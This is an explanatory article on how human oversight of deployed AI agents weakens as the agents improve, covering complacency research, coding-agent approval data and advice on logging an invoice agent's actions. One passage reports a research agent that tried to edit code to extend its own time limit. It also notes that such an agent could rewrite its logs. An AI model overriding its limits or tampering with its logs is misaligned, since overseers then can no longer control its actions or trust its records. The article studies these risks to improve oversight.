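# Monitoring deployed AI agents and the people who check them: how to detect declining oversight

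## How oversight can weaken while an agent improves

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks and can change things in the world, such as files, payments or code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that this leaves the agent room to decide how to pursue the goal, and that a small mistake can cascade through a workflow because agents move fast and act across many systems at once. Organisations that deploy agents therefore usually want some check on them, often a human reviewer who approves, rejects or inspects what an agent proposes or has done.

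A reviewer's attention and skill change with the agent's performance. When an agent is nearly always right, its reviewer finds few errors, and several decades of experiments suggest that people who find few errors tend to look less carefully. Improving the agent can therefore weaken oversight, and an organisation that watches only the overall results may not notice.

### Reliability and oversight as separate quantities

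The reliability of an agent and the quality of its oversight need separate measures. For the agent, the basic measure is the error rate: the share of its proposed actions that are wrong, before any review. For the oversight, it is the catch rate: the share of the agent's errors that review detects and stops. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. An agent error that passes review is an escaped error. The number of these depends on both sides:

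escaped errors = number of actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In an invented example, a company's agent proposes 2,000 invoice payments a week, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. At first the agent errs on 5% of payments, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct payments. A year later the agent errs on 1% of payments, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly rejects 0.2% of the correct payments. The last column shows what would happen if an update to the agent then returned its error rate to 5% while the reviewer's rates stayed at 40% and 0.2%.

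| Per week | At first | A year later | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errors | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 | 40 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| Correct payments wrongly rejected | 19 | about 4 | about 4 |

After a year, the finance department makes 12 wrong payments a week instead of 20, and fewer suppliers are waiting for money that the reviewer held back by mistake. But the reviewer's catch rate has halved, from 80% to 40%. At 80%, only 4 errors a week would get through, so the weaker review lets through 8 extra errors a week. The agent's improvement hides them because the total number of wrong payments still fell.

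The decline in oversight becomes visible after the update. The agent is now as unreliable as it was on the first day, but 60 errors a week escape, three times the original number. With a catch rate of 40%, escapes would return to the original 20 a week even if the error rate rose only to about 1.7%.

The formula also implies that escaped errors increase only if the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate fell to a fifth and the missed share tripled (from 20% to 60%), so escapes fell to three fifths. As long as the agent's error rate stays at 1%, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through only 20 errors a week, the same number as at first. The danger is that the agent gets worse again, or that the few remaining errors do more harm than the many old ones did, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

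### Why a catch rate falls

Suppose an invoice lists a different bank account number from the one on file for the supplier, and the agent proposes to pay it anyway. A reviewer can let the payment through for at least four reasons.

The reviewer may skip the supplier's file because the agent has been right about account numbers for months. This is automation complacency, which means reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Or the reviewer may open the file, see the mismatch and approve the payment anyway because the agent has marked the account as verified. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, and reports that both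 occur in experts and novices.

In vigilance decrement, attention fades during long watching, so a reviewer who was careful in the morning misses the mismatch late in the afternoon. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* attributes vigilance decrement to time on the task and complacency to experience with a highly reliable system. A person can therefore suffer vigilance decrement while watching a system that fails quite often.

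The last reason is loss of skill. The reviewer reads the invoice attentively but has not processed one by hand for a year, and no longer remembers which changes of bank details are routine and which are suspicious. This loss develops over months or years, and rest does not reverse it.

In practice, these causes occur together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This seems to combine complacency and vigilance decrement. The catch rate falls whichever of these causes is at work, so a fall shows that oversight has weakened but not why. The remedy still depends on the cause, since breaks should help a tired reviewer but won't teach anyone to recognise a fraudulent invoice.

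### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers operators in process industries and on flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that a designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

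Bainbridge argues that operators who only monitor a plant can lose the skills they need to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault develops only through use and feedback, and comes to mind easily only if the person uses it often. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore now be inexperienced. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something is already wrong, and the operator lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no such time. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The equivalent at the invoice company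 would be a first reviewer who used to do the accounts by hand, followed by a successor who joined after the agent was introduced.

She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Where the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator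 can at best decide whether the result looks acceptable.

This leads to her "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to invoices, because it concerns people who watch a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas the reviewer has a decision to make on every payment. The written log is a closer parallel, since a person can click "approve" 2,000 times a week without reading much. The comparison also fits better for agents that run long tasks, such as writing software, where the problem is probably worse than in Bainbridge's plants. Mitchell and colleagues note that such agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such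 as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training on those approvals would favour confident, skimmable proposals over correct ones, making review even harder. If this happens, a rising approval rate would be very weak evidence that the proposals are getting better.

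### The valley of dangerous complacency

*Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, a short entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, argues that greater reliability can leave people less safe overall. It compares three robotic cars. The first makes the correct decision 99% of the time, so its driver has to grab the steering wheel daily and stays alert and in practice. The second is right 99.99% of the time, and its driver has to intervene on only one day in 100. Because monitoring feels unrewarding and the car seems safe, the driver becomes less attentive and less skilled, and after a couple of months the car crashes. The third is right 100% of the time, so its driver can safely relax. In this example, safety falls as reliability rises from 99% and recovers only when the car is close to perfect.

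This is a thought experiment without data, but it can be tested with the escaped-errors formula. Going from 99% to 99.99% cuts the car's errors by a factor of 100. For crashes to become more frequent, the share of errors that the driver misses has to grow more than a hundredfold, which is possible only if the driver of the 99% car missed fewer than one error in 100. That is believable for a driver who takes the wheel every day, but impossible for the invoice reviewer, who missed one error in five from the start. So the valley in its strict form requires oversight that was excellent to begin with. Where oversight was only decent, the more realistic worry is that checking weakens over a long period with few errors, and then a bad update raises the error rate again.

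"Complacency trap" has no settled technical definition. *The Complacency Trap*, an essay on workplace training, uses it to describe how repetition undermines attention in regulated industries. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls a related idea the "reliability trap". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) focuses on skill and argues that the faster AI overtakes people at a task, the faster they lose hands-on familiarity with it. Here, a complacency trap is a situation in which an agent's growing reliability weakens the checking that its remaining errors require, while the usual figures look better.

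### When less checking is sensible

Reduced checking is not always a failure. At first, the invoice reviewer looked at 25 payments for each error stopped. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who still caught 80% of errors would look at 125 payments to stop one error. The same hours might prevent more harm elsewhere, such as in vetting new suppliers. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that vigilance also becomes more expensive to pay for as AI becomes more reliable.

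*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises the research definition of complacency, which requires a person who monitors an automated system, monitoring that is suboptimal or below some normative rate, and failures that result from the shortfall. Anyone who alleges complacency therefore needs an idea of how much checking would have been right.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to the way participants divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way, but they became more efficient over time. The paper calls this improvement inconsistent with the view that complacency explained their poor monitoring. In the same model, however, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation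 was, so the result only partly supports checking less.

A catch rate can even halve without any change in the reviewer. Suppose that 80 of the original 100 weekly errors were easy to spot, such as duplicate invoices, and the reviewer caught 90% of those and 40% of the 20 hard ones. That makes 72 + 8 = 80 caught. If the agent then stops making the easy errors, the same reviewer working just as hard catches 8 of the remaining 20, or 40%. Oversight really is weaker against the errors that are left, but the reviewer isn't slacking. (In the example the false rejection rate also fell, from 1% to 0.2%. That points towards a reviewer who queries less, though clearer proposals from the agent could have the same effect.)

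Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*), which is one reason to use the word carefully. Giving one person 2,000 payments a week to approve is a design choice of this kind.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that the problem will fade as users get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while keeping track of a plan already running. This argument is strong for agents that chain many steps together, but it seems weaker for invoices, where each proposal is a single item that the reviewer can look at on its own.

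Less checking is a fault only when it falls below what the remaining risk warrants. That risk depends on the current error rate, how likely that rate is to change, how much harm an undetected error does, and whether anyone can reverse it. People tend to judge the risk by how things went last time. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A track team walked back after lunch without having the line closed to trains, because the same walk earlier had passed without incident. An invoice company may reasonably halve its checking because the agent errs on 1% of payments, provided it has some way to find out when that rate changes.

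## Evidence that people check reliable systems less

The clearest evidence that people check reliable systems less comes from laboratory experiments, on tasks that only partly resemble checking an invoice queue. Experimenters can measure a catch rate directly because they decide when the automation fails, and so know how many failures there were. Companies rarely know how many times their own agents have failed. The evidence on agents is recent and plentiful, but harder to interpret.

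### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability.

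*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability the routine caught 14 of them (87.5%), leaving two for the person to find, and at low reliability it caught 9 (56.25%), leaving seven. After the fourth block the variable group was detecting over 80% of the failures, while the constant group stayed at a low level. Both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges without automation, so the difference wasn't due to ability.

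For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automatic routine off, which is the closest laboratory equivalent to the bad update in the invoice example. The constant group's detection improved when failures suddenly became common, but it did not reach the variable group's level within those 20 minutes.

However, the level of reliability made no significant difference, and people monitored constantly good automation about as badly as constantly mediocre automation. The experiment therefore shows that checking weakens when reliability stays constant, but not that it weakens as reliability improves. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities of 99% or more, but the experiment did not test reliabilities that high.

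The effect also vanished when monitoring was the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. In the full simulation, the experimenters had told people to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, while still supervising the automation. Some of the neglect may have been a reasonable response to that instruction. An invoice reviewer who fits approvals in between phone calls to suppliers resembles the participants with three tasks, and one who does nothing else resembles the participants with one. (Half-hour sessions can't rule out that the second reviewer tires over a full day.)

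Experience and training seem to offer limited protection. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Hiring senior reviewers or reminding them to be careful will therefore probably not help much. But "simple practice" mostly means more time on the task. The variable-reliability result suggests that regularly seeing the automation do badly is more useful, since people who saw this kept checking.

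### Rare errors and the decision threshold

Research on visual search varies how rare the errors are, which the flight simulation did not. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rare, volunteers also tended to give up in less time than it typically took to find one.

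Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), the effect largely disappeared. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, used harder, baggage-like pictures, and the chance to correct an answer did not solve the problem. Giving reviewers a short time to take back an approval would therefore probably catch some slips, but not errors they never saw.

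The other misses could come from lost attention or from a changed standard of evidence. Wolfe and colleagues addressed this question in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from a non-target. The criterion, or decision threshold, is how much evidence the person wants before answering "target". A person who adopts a stricter threshold misses more targets and raises fewer false alarms, with no loss of ability. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the threshold had shifted and sensitivity had not changed, so on their account the shift explains essentially all of the extra misses.

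In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010), Wolfe and Van Wert argued that how often targets appear affects two thresholds, one for judging each item and one for deciding when to stop searching. A manager who saw a reviewer stop searching early would probably call it inattention.

The same theory can split up the fall in the invoice example. Sensitivity, written d′, is

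d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. At first, with a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 1%, d′ is about 3.2. A year later, at 40% and 0.2%, it is about 2.6. If only the threshold had moved, a reviewer with the original sensitivity and a false rejection rate of 0.2% would still catch about 61% of errors. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for about 19 of the 40 percentage points by which the catch rate fell. The other 21 points require lower sensitivity, which could come from hastier reading, lost skill, or a harder mix of remaining errors. This split is rough. It assumes two normal curves of equal width, and it leans heavily on a false rejection rate that rests on about four payments a week.

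Experts under real working conditions show the low-prevalence effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive and missed 12%. Harder cases can't explain the gap because the images were identical, but the later readers may have tried harder in a special session.

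The direction of the effect probably carries over to invoices better than its size, because a reviewer compares records instead of scanning a picture, and some mismatches are unmistakable once the right file is open. In the 2005 experiment, a tenfold fall in prevalence, from 10% to 1%, roughly doubled the share of targets missed. In the invented example, a fivefold fall in the error rate triples the share of errors missed, which rarity alone would be unlikely to do. The total number of misses in the experiment still fell as targets became rarer, from about 16 per 1,000 pictures to 3.

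### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

Loss of skill should appear even when the automation is off, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

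The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

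The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Patients were not randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI after its introduction, so those examined without it may have differed from the earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed. Workload also rose, from 795 procedures in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Unless the AI was useless or harmful, this suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Three months also seems short for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get used to waiting for a highlight on the screen.

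Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed, so the detection rate also can't show what share of patients with adenomas the doctors identified. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance before and after introducing an agent, but it is only moderate evidence that AI made these doctors worse.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Much of the field data on agents comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users could switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around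 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

The first pair of figures looks like growing complacency, and the second is Anthropic's main reason for thinking otherwise. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because every step already waits for an answer. An experienced user may let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. That could be better oversight, particularly in software, where users can run tests on the result. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which fits a sensible reduction in checking. (Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.)

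But the rise in interruptions is a weak sign of vigilance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that, in the same data, experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

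The figures also compare new users with experienced ones rather than tracking the same people over time. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval probably came from people discovering that they could turn it on.

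Researchers would need to know how many bad actions users failed to stop to tell the two explanations apart, because someone who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping nearly every serious error or hardly any of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither article gives the period or the sample behind its figure, so the difference is poor evidence that the approval rate rose. The figures also cover only the prompts that people still see, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

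Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate doesn't establish it, because most of the commands are probably safe. Similarly, if the share of correct payments rose from 95% to 99% over a year, a perfect invoice reviewer's approval rate would rise with it. According to the same August article, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so people do push back in some situations. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most, or the stream of small requests may have worn them out. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rates would differ even if people read both with equal care.

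### A planted dangerous command

In the August article, Anthropic also describes an experiment that comes much closer to measuring a catch rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

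Among the findings on agents, this is the most direct evidence that checking weakens with repeated approval. The study used known errors and a large sample, and it found a steep decline. It also suggests that checking was already weak before most of the decline, because more than four in five dangerous commands got through even near the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to people at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so a mistaken approval could not damage a project they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. The decline with session length is harder to interpret than the overall figure. Unless the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared, testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with. The decline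 also happened within a single session, so it could reflect fatigue as much as trust built up over months.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In the article, the company announces that its automated grader, auto mode, will replace manual approval as the default for many users, and reports that the grader blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent replication with people working on their own code would be very useful, though Anthropic's interest doesn't make the experiment wrong.

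### Reviews of agents' code over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

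(These approval rates are far lower than Claude Code's because a review can also end in a comment without a verdict, and because a pull request is a finished piece of work rather than a single command.)

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of *human* developers' pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Typical pull request size had not changed much. When the researchers separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date contributed little. They favour habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences, but say they can't rule out a rational response to better code.

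That caveat matters more than the paper's title suggests. All the agents received updates during 2025, and better agents would also produce rising approval for agents alone. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. It is also hard to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers attribute this to longer queues, but their data don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

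The study does track the same people over months of real work, unlike the comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. An average across a team could therefore hide one reviewer who has nearly stopped checking and another who has become stricter.

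### Deference on judgement calls

Reviewers may also adopt an agent's view when there is no clear error to find. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news article on the trial, reports that the analysts made four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers picked an option at random and told the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

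The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

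Because both options were reasonable, following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial did not measure how many errors these analysts would have missed. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a reviewer's independent opinion. If the invoice agent explains why an unusual payment is legitimate before the reviewer has looked at it, the reviewer's agreement may add little information. The agent had less influence where numbers constrained the answer. 54% of analysts recommended expanding a fictional farm advice programme when the agent favoured the approach that pointed to expansion, against 36% when it favoured a different approach.

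### The missing field studies

None of these studies measures how reviewers' catch rate on an agent's real work changes over a long period. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for many months and independently find out which of the agent's actions were wrong, including those nobody questioned. They would also have to record how often the agent made errors and what kinds, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a reviewer was facing harder errors or had stopped reading. The mammography study used known cases in a real workplace but didn't involve an agent. Anthropic's testers worked with an agent and a known error, but only for one session on someone else's project. The GitHub reviewers did months of real work, but nobody knows which of the changes they approved were faulty.

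There is even less evidence outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. It adds that users may loosen their supervision more slowly, or in a different way, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Results from coding may not predict what an invoice reviewer does, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

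Researchers also know little about how quickly checking recovers when an agent gets worse, which determines how much harm a bad update does. In the flight simulator, the constant group still had not reached the level of the others after 20 minutes of complete failure. Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 trials and found that people's thresholds followed it in both directions. An invoice reviewer might adjust in the same way, but only after noticing that errors have become more common, and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors will miss most of the new ones.

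## What to record, and what the law requires

Researchers have little long-run data linking agents' errors to their reviewers' decisions, but a company that deploys an agent can collect its own. For each action, it needs one record of what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what happened afterwards. The invoice company may already hold all of this in separate places, such as the agent's log, the approval software and the accounts, but joining them later can be hard. At three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025, participants named logging across distributed systems as one of the barriers to monitoring (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

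### A record for one payment

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The agent proposes to pay it, and the reviewer approves. The complete record might look like this, where the trace is the stored record of the agent's steps:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Payment 48213, proposed on 3 March 2026 |
| Task and risk class | Supplier invoice for €8,640; standard risk (known supplier, under €10,000) |
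| Versions | Model snapshot of 12 January; prompt 17; supplier-lookup tool 3.1; payment tool 2.0 |
| Trace | Read invoice (account ending 9026); looked up supplier (account on file ending 4471); compared supplier names only; wrote "account verified"; proposed payment |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen version 6: supplier, amount, due date, "account verified"; account on file behind a link |
| Review | Reviewer R3; opened 10:42:07, decided 10:42:19 |
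| Decision and reason | Approved; no reason required for this risk class |
| Execution | Bank transfer on 4 March |
| Outcome | 9 April: supplier reports non-payment. 14 April: finance confirms fraud. Loss of €8,640. Label: agent error, escaped |

The screen displayed "account verified" and left the evidence against it behind a link. Without the field for what the reviewer saw, the approval would look careless. The company should probably fix the agent's comparison and the screen before it says anything to R3.

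The risk class lets the company compare payments of similar risk and weigh a €50 mistake differently from a €50,000 one. The record should keep the class originally assigned to the payment. The company's rule was based on the amount and whether the supplier was known, and did not account for the change of bank details. If someone reclassified the payment as high-risk after the fraud, the record would no longer contain the evidence that the rule was faulty.

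Written reasons are most useful for rejections and for approvals of high-risk payments. A reviewer who had to type a reason for all 2,000 payments a week would soon type the same one each time, much like Bainbridge's operators with their written logs.

The company should also record what happens after each rejection. A rejection was probably right if the agent resubmits the payment with a corrected amount, and probably wrong if the company later pays the invoice unchanged. The company can tell these cases apart only if the resubmission carries the original payment's number.

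### Why every record needs versions

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2% in May, the same month that the vendor replaces the model, the company rewrites the prompt and an engineer updates the lookup tool. If the records contain only dates, nobody can tell which change caused the rise. Including the model, prompt and tool versions in each record lets the company compare payments that differ in only one of them, such as those from a week when half the payments still ran on the old prompt. The company may not be able to add the versions later, especially if it called the model by a general name that the vendor reassigns to each new release.

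Version records don't help much if everything changes at the same time, so the company should stagger its changes where it can. It can't always do this, and participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

The reviewers' tools and rules, including the screen, the written instructions and the rule that assigns risk classes, also have versions. If the catch rate drops in the week after a redesign moves the account number behind a link, the redesign is a more plausible first explanation than complacency.

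Running an old payment through the agent again can't replace a missing trace. Rao and colleagues note that an agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

The fraud in the example came to light 37 days after the agent proposed the payment. The payment number has to appear in both the bank reference and the complaint form, so that whoever answers the supplier can attach the complaint to the right record.

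The outcome field needs entries for "confirmed correct", "confirmed wrong" and "unknown". Most payments will stay unknown, and it would be a mistake to count them as correct. A supplier who is missing money will complain, but one who was paid twice may not. This problem is common in deployed systems, where correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

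Late complaints also make recent weeks look better than older ones. Suppose 12 errors escape every week, and suppliers report a third of them within four weeks and two thirds within twelve. A week that ended four weeks ago then has 4 known errors, and a week that ended twelve weeks ago has 8. A chart of known errors by week would show them halving, although the actual number had stayed the same. Comparing weeks at the same age avoids this, for example by counting only errors reported within 60 days of payment. This requires recording the date of each report as well as each payment.

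Even a well-kept complaint record misses the errors that nobody reports, so the company can't calculate a catch rate from it.

### Which traces to keep, and for how long

Storing only a sample of the traces saves money but loses most of the cases worth investigating. If the invoice company kept a random 10%, it would have the trace for about one of the 12 errors that escape each week. It couldn't choose to keep the other 11, because the complaints that reveal them arrive after it has decided what to store.

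For invoices, the company should therefore probably keep every trace until most complaints have come in, perhaps for six months. It could then keep every trace involving a rejection, reversal or loss, and a random 5% of the rest. It should record the 5% sampling rate, because each sampled trace represents 20 payments, and anyone who ignored this would greatly overestimate the error rate. Full storage is harder to justify for agents that work on one task for hours. Participants in the NIST workshops specifically mentioned the cost of monitoring lengthy agent tasks.

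A company can store every trace, but people will read only a small part of them because reading takes so long. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. If the invoice agent's traces were as long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 960 hours to read 2,000 of them.

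Passi and Singh call an agent's own summary a poor substitute for a record, because a model's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their criticism applies most strongly to explanations that a model writes afterwards. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who see promising early signs that the reasoning a model writes while it works can be used for monitoring. Neither kind of account proves that the agent carried out a check, such as comparing two account numbers.

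The company can use a program to check the summary against the raw log. For each claim, such as "account verified", the program looks for the tool call that would support it and compares the values. In the example, it would find 9026 on the invoice and 4471 on file, and could stop the payment before the reviewer saw it. Since the program checks only claims that somebody anticipated, a person should also read a few randomly chosen logs in full.

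The software that runs the tools should write the log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI in which a research agent hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. An agent that can rewrite its own limits might also rewrite its log, whether or not that counts as deception.

The company can keep the summary fields longer than the traces because they take up little space. If its catch rate falls over a year, it will need to compare the remaining errors with those from the first weeks to see whether they were harder to catch, which it can't do if it deletes everything after six months. The vendor may also hold some of the data. Passi and Singh recommend that companies make log access and retention periods conditions of adopting an agent, so that a later investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

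### What auditors, live monitors and managers need to see

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, watching it live, and steering the agent, which means setting its instructions and limits before it starts. Their cases come from one lab and don't show how common the failures they describe are, but they are specific enough to help decide what to record.

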